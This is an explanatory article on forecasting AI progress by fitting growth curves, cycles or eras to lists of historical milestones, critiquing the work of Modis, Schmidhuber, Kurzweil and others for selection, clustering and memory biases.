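# Forecasting AI progress by fitting stages or cycles to historical computing milestones

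## What it means to forecast AI from past milestones

Forecasting AI from past milestones means listing dated breakthroughs, finding a pattern in their timing and extending it to predict future dates. A milestone is any dated event that the forecaster counts as a major breakthrough, such as the first mechanical calculator or the World Wide Web. Some lists cover only computing, while others go back to the domestication of fire or the Big Bang. The output is usually a year, which may be when the next breakthrough occurs, when progress peaks, or when a "singularity" arrives, a supposed date at which technical change becomes too fast for people to follow.

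The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes this passage as an early source. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would design still cleverer machines, and Vernor Vinge took up the argument in 1993. Neither relied on a list of past events. Other writers tried to derive a date from the historical record, and the results Sandberg collects differ widely. One series of cultural turning points converges on 2053 and a series of economic crises on about 2080, while a curve fitted to the history of physics has its midpoint in 1925, which would mean that physics progressed fastest about a century ago.

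### The four steps

*The New AI*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the method as picking the "greatest moments in computing history" and extrapolating, and calls the result a naive and speculative guess. That description is fair but leaves out some steps. They are easier to see in a small example, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which Sandberg reproduces.

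Hawkins first chose his events: five "mindsteps", by which he meant fundamental changes in how people understand the world. Then he turned them into numbers, in this case simply a calendar year and a place in the sequence. Third came the curve:

year of mindstep n = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + … + 1/4ⁿ)

Each term in the bracket is a quarter of the one before it, so each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the previous gap. The fourth step, reading off the future, is then arithmetic. The formula puts mindsteps at about 1543, 1926, 2021, 2045 and 2051, and because the bracket never adds up to more than one third, no mindstep falls after 2053. Such a limit is a convergence date, the date at which ever-shorter gaps add up to a fixed total. The formula has three constants (a starting year, a scale and the ratio of one quarter), and Hawkins had only five dates from which to set them.

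Most of the argument is about which events to choose, but the second step, turning their dates into numbers, also matters because each method produces a different graph from the same dates. A forecaster can use the gaps between events, or count events per year or up to a given year, as *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) does with famous AI systems. A forecaster can also use the gaps as a proxy for something else. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) treats a short gap after a milestone as a sign that the milestone added a lot of complexity to human life.

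Some authors carry out the third step by dividing the record into periods instead of fitting a curve. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras, each with a dominant way of computing. The boundaries between eras are marked by events such as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forecasting from such periods requires assuming that the present one will end roughly as the earlier ones did.

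### Measured series and expert opinion

Milestone fitting resembles extending a measured trend, such as the falling price of chips or the rising test scores of AI models, but a milestone has only a date, not a measured value. By contrast, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives each major release a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the figure for GPT-4 at 4 minutes. That figure doesn't depend on whether anyone regards GPT-4 as a breakthrough, and a sceptic can recalculate it from the task results. No measurement settles whether the World Wide Web belongs on a list with the first program-controlled computer, and a list by itself gives no reason to treat the two as equally large advances.

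The two kinds of data are not perfectly distinct. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* is itself a critique that derives new values from METR's public data and examines how well they capture what AI models can do. A yearly count of famous AI systems falls between the two kinds, since it is a proper series but someone had to decide which systems were famous.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, covers the quantitative methods in common use. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence, defined more loosely, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Other methods extend measured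 trends or estimate when machines will match some anchor, such as the computing capacity of the brain, based on growth in computing power. The review does not describe fitting curves to milestones. Jin and colleagues, who use that method, class it as statistical modelling, alongside surveys and the automated study of research papers.

All of these methods struggle to forecast a target that nobody has yet reached, but milestone fitting uses fewer inputs than the others. Survey respondents can weigh anything they know, including recent news, and forecasters who model computing power have to state a mechanism that others can criticize. A milestone forecaster relies heavily on judgement to draw up the list of events, and after that uses only their dates. The forecast changes when somebody adds an event or fits a different curve.

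### Three kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement between milestone forecasters is about which of three growth formulas is correct. The formulas give quite different forecasts, but this is easy to miss because people call all very fast growth "exponential" in ordinary speech.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

y(t) = a · exp(k·t)

Here a is the starting value and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant. The values become enormous but remain finite at every date.

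Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that itself rises:

y(t) = C / (T − t)

As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and y goes to infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is where the forecasting term comes from. With C = 1,000 and T = 10, the value is 100 at the start, 200 at t = 5, 400 at t = 7.5 and 800 at t = 8.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Hawkins's formula is a version of this for separate events. If the gaps between milestones shrink by a fixed ratio, the number of milestones per year grows hyperbolically.

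Sandberg describes a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate g·X^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, but if φ is even slightly greater, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Using such a model doesn't require believing that knowledge can become infinite. Sandberg interprets the infinity as a sign that the formula has left the range in which it applies and that some other process will take over before then.

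Logistic growth starts almost exponentially and levels off:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/w))

L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and is rising fastest, and w sets how gradual the rise is. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the growth rate as k·(1 − y/L)·y. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the growth rate is approximately k·y and the curve resembles an exponential.

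### An invented example

Suppose three forecasters model a yearly count of AI systems, papers or users, where t is the number of years since counting began. The first expects the count to follow the logistic curve 1000/(1+exp(−(t−10)/2)), which has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 10. The second expects the exponential 1000·exp((t−10)/2). The third also expects a logistic curve, but with a ceiling of 10,000, so its midpoint must move to about year 14.6 to keep the early values the same.

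| Year | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 881 | 4,249 | 7,389 |

In year 4 the first two forecasters expect about 47 and 50. Ten years later they expect about 881 and 7,389. If the real count in year 4 is 48 or 49, both forecasts are close, and a small counting error would hide the difference between them. When the exponential has reached a given percentage of the lower logistic curve's ceiling, it exceeds that curve by the same percentage, which is 5 percent in year 4. The two curves therefore separate clearly only once growth nears the ceiling, and the level of the ceiling is itself in dispute.

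Better measurement would help only to a limited extent. Three exact values are enough to fix a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster already knows that the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point could not determine the ceiling.

METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped model to the same data, with separate terms for the abilities of base models and the later gains from "reasoning" models. The S-shape has by far the smallest error of the three growth shapes the paper tries within this model. When the two forecasts are extended to the start of 2029, METR's curve keeps getting steeper, while the S-shaped one flattens in the near future. According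 to the paper, the two fits are not directly comparable because they minimise different measures of error. The most important number in the S-shaped forecast is the midpoint of the reasoning term, and it is also the number the data constrain least, because that midpoint still lay ahead when the paper came out in February 2026.

### Fit and test

In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data that the forecaster used to draw it. It is usually summarized by R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. An out-of-sample test compares the forecast with data that played no part in making it. In the invented example, all three curves fit the in-sample data well in year 4, but at least two will fail an out-of-sample test by year 14.

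A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. Several authors fitted world population with the hyperbola C/(T − t), which matched the historical figures well, but Sandberg notes that population has fallen below the curve since about 1970. Logistic curves have produced forecasts that were too low. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 which forecast that Covid-19 infections would peak in late October of that year, for a worldwide total of 14.12 million. When they wrote in September 2021, the number was at least ten times as high.

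That second miss probably came partly from a bias in logistic fits. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real midpoint arrived. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias: a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. It advises making several fits and preferring the one with the highest ceiling. It also reports that some researchers think no ceiling estimated before the midpoint should be trusted. A logistic fit that shows progress peaking at about the present is therefore weak evidence of a peak, since such fits tend to show one there anyway. An exponential has the opposite defect, because it has no term for slowing down and so cannot forecast a slowdown, however much data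 it is fitted to.

A forecaster can test a curve without waiting for new data by hiding the last part of the record, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden part. This is routine with a monthly series but awkward with milestones, because there may be only five or fourteen of them and a new one may take decades to arrive. Even the hidden milestones are not quite an independent test if whoever chose them already had the pattern in mind.

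### Four families of forecast

Forecasters have looked for four main kinds of pattern. Some, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Schmidhuber in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, fit a steady rule to the shrinking intervals between breakthroughs and extend it, sometimes to a convergence date. Modis fits a single S-curve to the whole sequence, so that milestones crowd together up to the midpoint and then spread out. A third group sees repeating cycles of rise and decline and estimates when the current one will end, as Jin and colleagues do for deep learning, the technique behind current AI. A fourth group divides history into successive eras, each with one dominant technology or a steady growth rate, and estimates when the next era will begin.

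## How the lists of milestones are made

All four kinds of forecast start from a list of dated events. The best documented lists are by the physicist Theodore Modis, who printed the raw dates behind his first list, so readers can trace them from thirteen separate sources to the final graph. Other forecasters also rely on his data. According to Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), Ray Kurzweil reused the data for four charts in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. A flaw in the list weakens both men's forecasts, because Kurzweil took the data as evidence of an approaching singularity and Modis takes them as evidence that change will soon slow down.

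### Thirteen lists and 28 dates

Modis first tried the idea on 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. A logistic curve fitted them, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased. Modis responded in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) by merging thirteen lists, one his own and twelve by other people. The twelve include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, several chronologies of human evolution, and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer wrote for Modis. By his count, the thirteen lists contain 302 dates, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

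Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the Universe. The other authors arranged events for other purposes. Sagan, the museum and Boyer gave no precise years, so Modis supplied them. Boyer's list ended with two future milestones, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans, which Modis left out.

The sources disagree widely about dates. Their dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and one author puts the invention of writing at 40,000 years ago, where others put it at 5,000 to 6,300 years ago. To combine the dates, Modis sorted them all into time bins that widen toward the past, choosing the widths so that each bin received one cluster of events. He used the peak of each cluster as the date of what he calls a canonical milestone. There are 28 of these, and the last, dated 1995, is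 the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

Eight of the thirteen lists have no dated event from the last 1,000 years, except that two of the eight end with an entry for the present day. Boyer's list has two dates from the last 250 years, and Sagan's has one entry, which groups modern science, spaceflight and nuclear weapons together at zero years ago. The dates 50 years ago (the transistor, DNA and nuclear energy) and 5 years ago (the Internet) appear only on Modis's own list, which he says he added partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. The final gap in the canonical series, 45 years, therefore depends on the judgement of one person who had already seen the pattern in an earlier list.

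### The list of 2025

For his 2025 study, Modis dropped the cosmic and biological events and started with the domestication of fire. He kept the lists by Sagan and Boyer and one that he now credits jointly to himself and Eric Schwartz, a neuroscientist at Boston University. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The study names four scientists, two of them laureates, who saw the list and each suggested one or two additions. Modis grouped the resulting 128 events into 14 clusters, the last of which is "AI in 2023".

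*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the latest version of the analysis, describes the inputs as corroborated by world-renowned scientists. In the 2025 study, Modis wrote that the four scientists had "tacitly approved" them. This is weak corroboration, since a scientist who proposes one missing event has not reviewed the other 127, let alone how they are grouped.

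Even with the new sources, the twentieth-century milestones still come from only a few places. Boyer's last dated milestone is at about 1900 and Sagan has one lumped entry, so almost everything later must come from Modis and Schwartz, ChatGPT, or the handful of individual suggestions. ChatGPT learned from mostly recent text, so it probably reproduces what people now regard as important and is a poor substitute for a source written in another period.

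Several old milestones changed between the two studies. Fire moved from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, which puts it before *Homo sapiens* instead of after. Spoken language moved from a cluster 2.2 million years ago to one about 300,000 years ago. Agriculture and the first cities, previously separate milestones 8,200 years apart, became one. According to Modis, the older milestones hardly affect his curve, so these changes do little damage to his forecast. But they give an idea of how much freedom a compiler has, even when the same person makes both lists.

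### What selection and clustering do to the gaps

Adding an event to a list splits one gap into two shorter ones. Richard Coren's book *The Evolutionary Trajectory*, which Modis cites as independent support, goes directly from printing in about 1445 to digital computing in about 1945. Modis puts the Industrial Revolution and modern physics in between. The same five centuries are therefore one long gap in Coren's list and several shrinking gaps in Modis's, though both believe they are listing the major transitions.

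In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier pointed out that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and several failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also listed moral advances, from 1776 through the American Civil War and women's suffrage to civil rights, women's liberation and animal rights, which in the 1960s seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969. These examples prove only that a selective list can produce a false trend. Modis could fairly answer that he combined other people's lists to avoid this problem, though he had hardly any lists to combine for the last century.

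Less obviously, clustering makes the acceleration of progress look steadier. In Modis's own list of 2002, the gaps after the invention of writing are 2,500, 500, 1,325, 175, 275, 125, 50 and 45 years, so progress slows twice before the final acceleration. In the canonical list, where Christianity and gunpowder no longer have milestones of their own, the gaps are 2,470, 997, 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, each shorter than the one before. Across the whole canonical series, from the Big Bang onward, only one gap is longer than the gap before it, compared with four in Modis's own list.

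Averaging several lists is a legitimate way to remove the quirks of a single author, and this may account for some of the smoothing. But the widening bins would produce shrinking gaps by themselves. Modis's papers do not include the following check. If one notable event occurs every ten years, the events can be sorted into bins that double in width: 100 to 200 years ago, 200 to 400, 400 to 800, and 800 to 1,600. The average dates in these bins are about 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 years ago, so the gaps between them, going forward in time, are 600, 300 and 150 years. History seems to move twice as fast at each step even though the rate of events is constant, whereas bins of equal width would have given equal gaps.

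The binned dates therefore can't show that the acceleration is real, since the procedure would return much the same result without any acceleration. The bins didn't create Modis's pattern, though, because his own list accelerates before any binning. Modis defends his bins by saying that the clusters became obvious when he plotted the 302 dates on linear graphs with various bin sizes, but he reports no test of whether 28 clusters describe the data better than 20 or 40 would. The 2025 study also includes an analysis of 56 "major" events that his sources mention at least twice. That analysis has an explicit rule that each occupied bin supplies one date, either that of its only event or the average of several.

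Clustering is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that all canonical milestones are equally important, which Modis needs to convert the gaps between them into amounts of complexity. In the 2025 paper, the modern physics cluster contains 19 events, including electricity, radio, the aeroplane and the First World War, and counts as one step, just like the Internet. But Modis remarks in the 2002 paper that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. By that rule, he should either count the cluster as far more than one step or divide it, which would shrink the gaps around it.

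### Dating by felt impact

The date given to a cluster of events can differ considerably from the dates of the events in it. In the appendix to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis warns that the asteroid collision seems too recent for this reason. The collision belongs to a milestone dated 55 million years ago, although the lists put the collision itself at about 65 million years ago. In the 2025 list, the First World War belongs to a milestone dated 1896.

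For the 2025 study, Modis adds the rule that each date marks when society began to feel the impact significantly, not when someone first documented the discovery. That is sensible if the aim is to measure social change, but nobody records the year in which an impact begins to be felt. The uncertainty hardly matters for agriculture, where a century either way is small compared with a gap of several thousand years, but for the last few milestones the uncertainty is a large part of the gap.

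The 28-year gap between the Internet (1995) and AI (2023) depends on how each is dated. Schmidhuber dates the World Wide Web to 1990, which would make the gap 33 years. Keeping 1995 but dating modern AI from the invention of the transformer in 2017 would make it 22. If AI dates from its earliest research, it comes before the Internet, and there is no final gap. The rule also doesn't fit every entry in the list. The 1995 milestone includes the sequencing of the human genome, but scientists announced the first draft only in 2000.

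The table gives the most recent gaps, in years, from three versions of Modis's dates. The 2026 paper uses the dates in the last column.

| Interval | 2002 | 2025, all events | 2025, major events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to Industrial Revolution | 316 | 311 | 287 |
| Industrial Revolution to modern physics | 123 | 127 | 103 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy and DNA | 50 | 55 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy and DNA to Internet | 45 | 44 | 46 |
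| Internet to AI | – | 28 | 28 |

In all three versions, the gaps become much shorter between the Renaissance and the middle of the twentieth century, but the versions differ after that. With all the events included, the gap shrinks from 55 years to 44, so milestones were still coming faster. With only the major events, it stays at 46. The difference comes from moving two cluster dates by a few years, and it affects the period for which a forecaster most needs to know whether the acceleration had already begun to fade.

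Modis attaches errors to his dates. In the 2025 study, the error is the average distance of a cluster's events from their mean, or half the bin's width if the bin holds a single event. In 2002, each peak in the last hundred years held only one entry, so he had no spread to measure. He assigned those peaks the average error of the other clusters and called the choice arbitrary. But the events in a cluster, such as radio and the First World War, are separate events that happened at different times, not repeated measurements of one quantity. Their spread measures how broad the cluster is, not how accurately it marks a turning point in history.

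These are statistical errors, which tend to cancel out in an average. Modis states that he did not try to estimate systematic errors, which push many dates or choices in the same direction and which averaging does not remove. In the 2002 paper he had named two sources of error that his figures leave out, conflicting dates for the same event and the assumption that all milestones are equally important. He did not mention that every compiler looks back from roughly the same year, which his critics consider the most serious source of error.

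### The memory objection

People know recent history in more detail than remote history. Suppose a history book gives equal space to each doubling of distance into the past, with one major event per doubling. An author writing in 2000 might then choose events from about 1975, 1950, 1900, 1800, 1600 and 1200. The gaps between these events shrink toward 2000 whatever actually happened. An author with the same habits writing in 1525 would choose events from about 1500, 1475, 1425 and 1325, and the gaps would shrink toward 1525 instead.

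Schmidhuber objected to his own list of accelerating events on the grounds that individuals and societies may devote a constant amount of memory to each successively larger interval of the past. He imagined a historian of 1525 who noticed that Western printing had appeared in about 1444, that Europeans had reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation had followed after another 24. If the gaps kept halving, the next events would come after 12 years, then 6, then 3, and history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber invented the historian and picked three dates whose gaps happen to halve neatly. Still, the example makes it easy to see why Kurzweil's appeal to several different historians didn't satisfy him, since they were all modern.

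A blog essay, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), puts the same idea into algebra. Let t be the number of years between an event and the present. If a compiler spaces events evenly along a logarithmic timeline, on which each tick is ten times further back than the last, then neighbouring events differ by a constant ratio:

t(older) / t(newer) = r

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

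(t(older) − t(newer)) / t(newer) = r − 1

The gap between two events is therefore always the same fraction of the time since the newer one. This relation is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, as in Kurzweil's milestone chart. The essay tests it on Modis's data with a straight-line fit of gap against age and reports an R² of 0.7. That is respectable, but on a linear scale the few cosmic events billions of years ago dominate the result, and the fit reveals almost nothing about the last five centuries. The essay allows that the acceleration may also have a real cause. Its author had earlier proposed that world population growth explains the acceleration of the last two thousand years, and left open how much each explanation contributes.

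On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly made a related point about the charts. He wrote that a log-log graph shows a singularity at time zero, and on these charts time zero is the present. Any such chart will therefore place the singularity at about the time it is drawn.

Sagan's list, one of Modis's sources, shows how a compiler's timeline can affect the spacing of milestones. Sagan fitted the history of the Universe into a single calendar year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. His entries come every 40 million years from 570 million to 210 million years ago, and every 400 or 500 years from the first dynasties of Egypt to the present. Modis complained that Sagan seemed to be reporting on each time slot in turn, "as if he is driven by the structure of the time buckets". Over the same 5,000 years since the first dynasties, the gaps between the canonical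 milestones shrink from 2,470 years to 45. Sagan divided his calendar equally and got equal gaps, so a compiler who thinks in terms of tens, hundreds and thousands of years ago would probably get shrinking ones, though one calendar can't prove that the other compilers worked that way.

Modis has raised this objection himself. In his 2012 chapter, he described being told that Facebook should be on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that fewer events naturally remain in collective memory the further back one looks, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He recalls keeping the passage despite the editor's vehement objections.

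Modis thinks his results hold up even though some older milestones may have been forgotten. In the 2025 study, he replies that a handful of the most important events should remain in memory even over 700,000 years. More importantly, the last six milestones, from the Renaissance onward, largely determine his fit, and people are unlikely to have forgotten a major turning point in so short a period. He also doubts that a recent milestone has gone unnoticed, since people recognised the importance of the Internet and AI at once, and that of nuclear energy even earlier.

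The reply deals with forgotten events but not with the grouping of several events into one milestone. Historians still remember the printing press, the voyages to America, gunpowder, Galileo and Kepler, but Modis's list combines them all into one milestone, while it divides the twentieth century much more finely. Someone compiling the list in 1650 might well have done the opposite. The dates in the window Modis relies on also follow the memory rule closely. They fall 542, 231, 104 and 49 years before 2000, each figure a little more than twice the next, and only the Internet, at 5 years, breaks the sequence.

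Modis's point about recognition is weaker than it looks, because he dates events by when people began to feel their impact, and events dated that way will nearly always seem to have been recognized immediately. In the paper first published in 2022, he wrote that there had been no milestone for 25 years, nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, although the transformer was by then five years old. The last six milestones, on which he relies, also come from the part of the record where he had the fewest independent sources.

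### A test with lists from other centuries

Lists compiled at different times could help distinguish real acceleration from selective memory. If milestones are accelerating toward a fixed date, a list from 1900 should point to roughly the same date as a list from 2000, with a wider margin of error because it has fewer events. If the pattern comes from memory, the convergence date should depend on when the list was compiled. A list from 1900 would converge soon after 1900, and one from 1700 soon after 1700. If both contribute, the date should move from one list to the next, but by less than the time between them.

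The test requires chronologies that people wrote at the time, with the same rules for clustering and dating applied to each. A modern list cut off at 1900 would not work, because its compiler knew which nineteenth-century discoveries would matter later and had already compressed the earlier centuries from a modern viewpoint.

Neither Modis nor Schmidhuber makes that comparison, and the 2006 essay doesn't either. They and others have instead compared modern lists with one another. Modis found that his thirteen sources agreed well, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* compares Kurzweil's chart with a similar graph by Panov, who counts "global phase transitions" per year. Such agreement makes it less likely that one author's taste produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out a bias that the authors share because they live at the same time.

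Modis's two studies, 23 years apart, are the closest thing to a repeated measurement, and both put the peak of change at about the time of writing. The memory objection would explain this, but so would a real peak lasting a few decades, and the studies are not fully independent because they share three lists. Studies several centuries apart would distinguish between these explanations much better, but they would be harder to compare. A chronicler in 1525 usually began with the Creation, a few thousand years earlier, and was more likely to list kings and prophets than inventions.

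## Forecasts from shrinking gaps between milestones

The simplest way to forecast a date from a list of milestones is to measure the gaps between them, work out how fast the gaps are shrinking, and assume they will keep shrinking at the same rate. Schmidhuber did this with a list short enough to check by hand, although he suspected the pattern might be an effect of how people remember the past.

### Schmidhuber's halving intervals

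Schmidhuber's sequence starts in 1623, when Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator. About two centuries later, between 1834 and 1840, Charles Babbage conceived a program-controlled computer. Another century later, between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing laid the theoretical foundations of computer science and Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computers. Half a century after that, in 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web.

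The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so Schmidhuber expected the next radical change about 25 years after the Web, by 2015. He expected later revolutions to come ever faster and converge between 2030 and 2040 in an "Omega point", a term he took from the philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. By then, he wrote, a single machine would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined, if Moore's law held. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

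The gaps between these dates do roughly halve. Measured from the middle of each range, they are 214, 99 and 54 years, so the second is 0.46 times the first and the third is 0.55 times the second. The choice of events is easier to dispute. Schmidhuber treats the half-century before the Web as predictable progress, in which engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes, tubes with transistors, and single transistors with chips. If the transistor of 1947 is counted as a milestone, the gaps become 214, 99, 11 and 43 years, which don't shrink steadily.

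Schmidhuber then extended the pattern to the whole of human history. He set the convergence date at 2040, counted a human lifetime as 80 years, and looked for major developments 512, 256, 128 lifetimes and so on before that date.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate year | Some of the developments he lists |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
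| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | First high civilizations, writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | A vast Asian empire, guns, the Renaissance, the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, the structure of DNA |
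| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Still to come when he wrote |

The 40,000-year regularity is less impressive because Schmidhuber allows each date an error of a little more than 10 percent. If that means 10 percent of the time between the date and 2040, an event matches the 1400 entry if it falls within 64 years of it, and the 760 entry if it falls within 128. These margins cover 192 of the 640 years between the two entries, or 30 percent, and the proportion is the same in every other interval. Historians can offer many candidate events for each interval, so at least one will usually fall within a margin.

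The long series also can't confirm the convergence date, because Schmidhuber chose 2040 first and counted back from it. Its next point after 2000 is 2020, whereas the computing sequence gives 2015, yet he cross-references the two as if they were the same event. He warns that he might have noticed only the patterns that suited him, since he was born in 1963, wanted to witness the Omega point and could not expect to live long past 2040.

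### How the ratio determines the date

The convergence date follows from two numbers, the length of the last gap, g, and the ratio r of each gap to the one before it. The future gaps are gr, gr², gr³ and so on. Call their sum S:

S = gr + gr² + gr³ + …

Multiplying by r gives the same series without its first term:

rS = gr² + gr³ + gr⁴ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S(1 − r) = gr, so S = gr/(1 − r). With a last gap of 50 years ending in 1990,

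convergence date = 1990 + 50r/(1 − r)

The formula works only if r is less than 1. If the gaps stay constant or grow, they never add up to a limit.

| Ratio r | Next milestone | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2010 | 2023 |
| 0.5 | 2015 | 2040 |
| 0.6 | 2020 | 2065 |
| 0.7 | 2025 | 2107 |
| 0.8 | 2030 | 2190 |

Raising the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the next milestone by ten years and the convergence date by more than forty. The convergence date becomes more sensitive to the ratio as the ratio rises, because the denominator, 1 − r, gets smaller. An increase of 0.01 in the ratio adds about two years to the convergence date near r = 0.5 and more than twelve near r = 0.8.

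Schmidhuber's range of 2030 to 2040 is narrower than his dates justify, even if one accepts all four milestones and assumes that the gaps shrink by a constant ratio. If the last gap is 54 years, the ratio between his first two gaps gives convergence in about 2036, and the ratio between the last two gives about 2055.

If the gaps keep halving, milestones after the Web would arrive in 2015, 2027, 2033, 2036 and so on, and the fifteenth would follow the fourteenth by about 13 hours. If each milestone has to change the world as much as the Web did, people would hardly have time to hear about one before the next arrived. If no gap could be shorter than ten years, the sequence would instead run 2015, 2027, 2037, 2047 and continue every ten years, with no convergence date.

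Gaps can also keep shrinking forever while their total grows without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out when infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time, a requirement he calls the Zeno condition. Steps that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it, since they never add up to more than two years. Steps that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum eventually exceeds any number. Both series begin with the same two terms, so a forecaster who knew only of gaps of 200 and 100 years could not tell whether the next gap would be 50 years or about 67. Schmidhuber's third gap is a single data point in favour of the converging series.

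Ord discusses AI systems that help to build their successors, where there is at least a reason for the steps to get shorter. He describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the early AI researchers. Suppose that AI systems do the research needed to double the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so if the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and the whole series takes 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years. Ord points out that better chips have required more and more labour and money, and that nobody can design and build a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short time. Critics can examine Solomonoff's mechanism and say which part of it would fail, but they can't do the same for Schmidhuber's milestones, such as the calculator and the Web, because he gives only their dates.

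### Why a constant ratio means hyperbolic growth

Suppose a milestone has just occurred and D years remain until the convergence date t\*. After the next milestone, rD years will remain. The next gap is therefore D − rD, or (1 − r)D. One milestone every (1 − r)D years is a rate of

milestones per year = 1 / [(1 − r)(t\* − t)]

Forecasting that each gap between milestones will be r times the previous one is equivalent to forecasting that the rate of milestones will follow the hyperbola C/(t\* − t), where C is 1/(1 − r) and t\* is the date on which the milestones converge. In Schmidhuber's sequence, r is 0.5 and t\* is 2040, so the rate is one milestone per 25 years in 1990 and one per 12.5 years in 2015.

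However, "halving" can refer to two rules that give very different forecasts. Suppose that in 2000 the next breakthrough is four years away. If each gap is half the previous one, breakthroughs occur in 2004, 2006, 2007 and so on, converging on 2008. If instead the typical gap halves every ten years, it is two years in 2010, one year in 2020 and about a day and a half in 2100. The rate of breakthroughs then grows exponentially, so they become extremely frequent but never converge on a date. Schmidhuber proposed the first rule, and Kurzweil, whose name is most closely associated with the singularity, proposed something close to the second.

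### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that biological and technological evolution speed up because each uses the products of one stage to create the next. Better tools, for example, make it easier to design still better tools. He describes a second feedback in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful, so the growth rate itself rises. Each method, or "paradigm", eventually reaches its limits, and then a new one takes over and growth continues.

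Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The figure seems to come from treating each decade as a block that proceeds at twice the rate of the last, beginning with twice the present rate:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) ≈ 20,500 years

If the doubling is smooth, the total is only about 14,800 years. That difference hardly affects his argument. It matters more that he doesn't define a year of progress in a way that others could measure.

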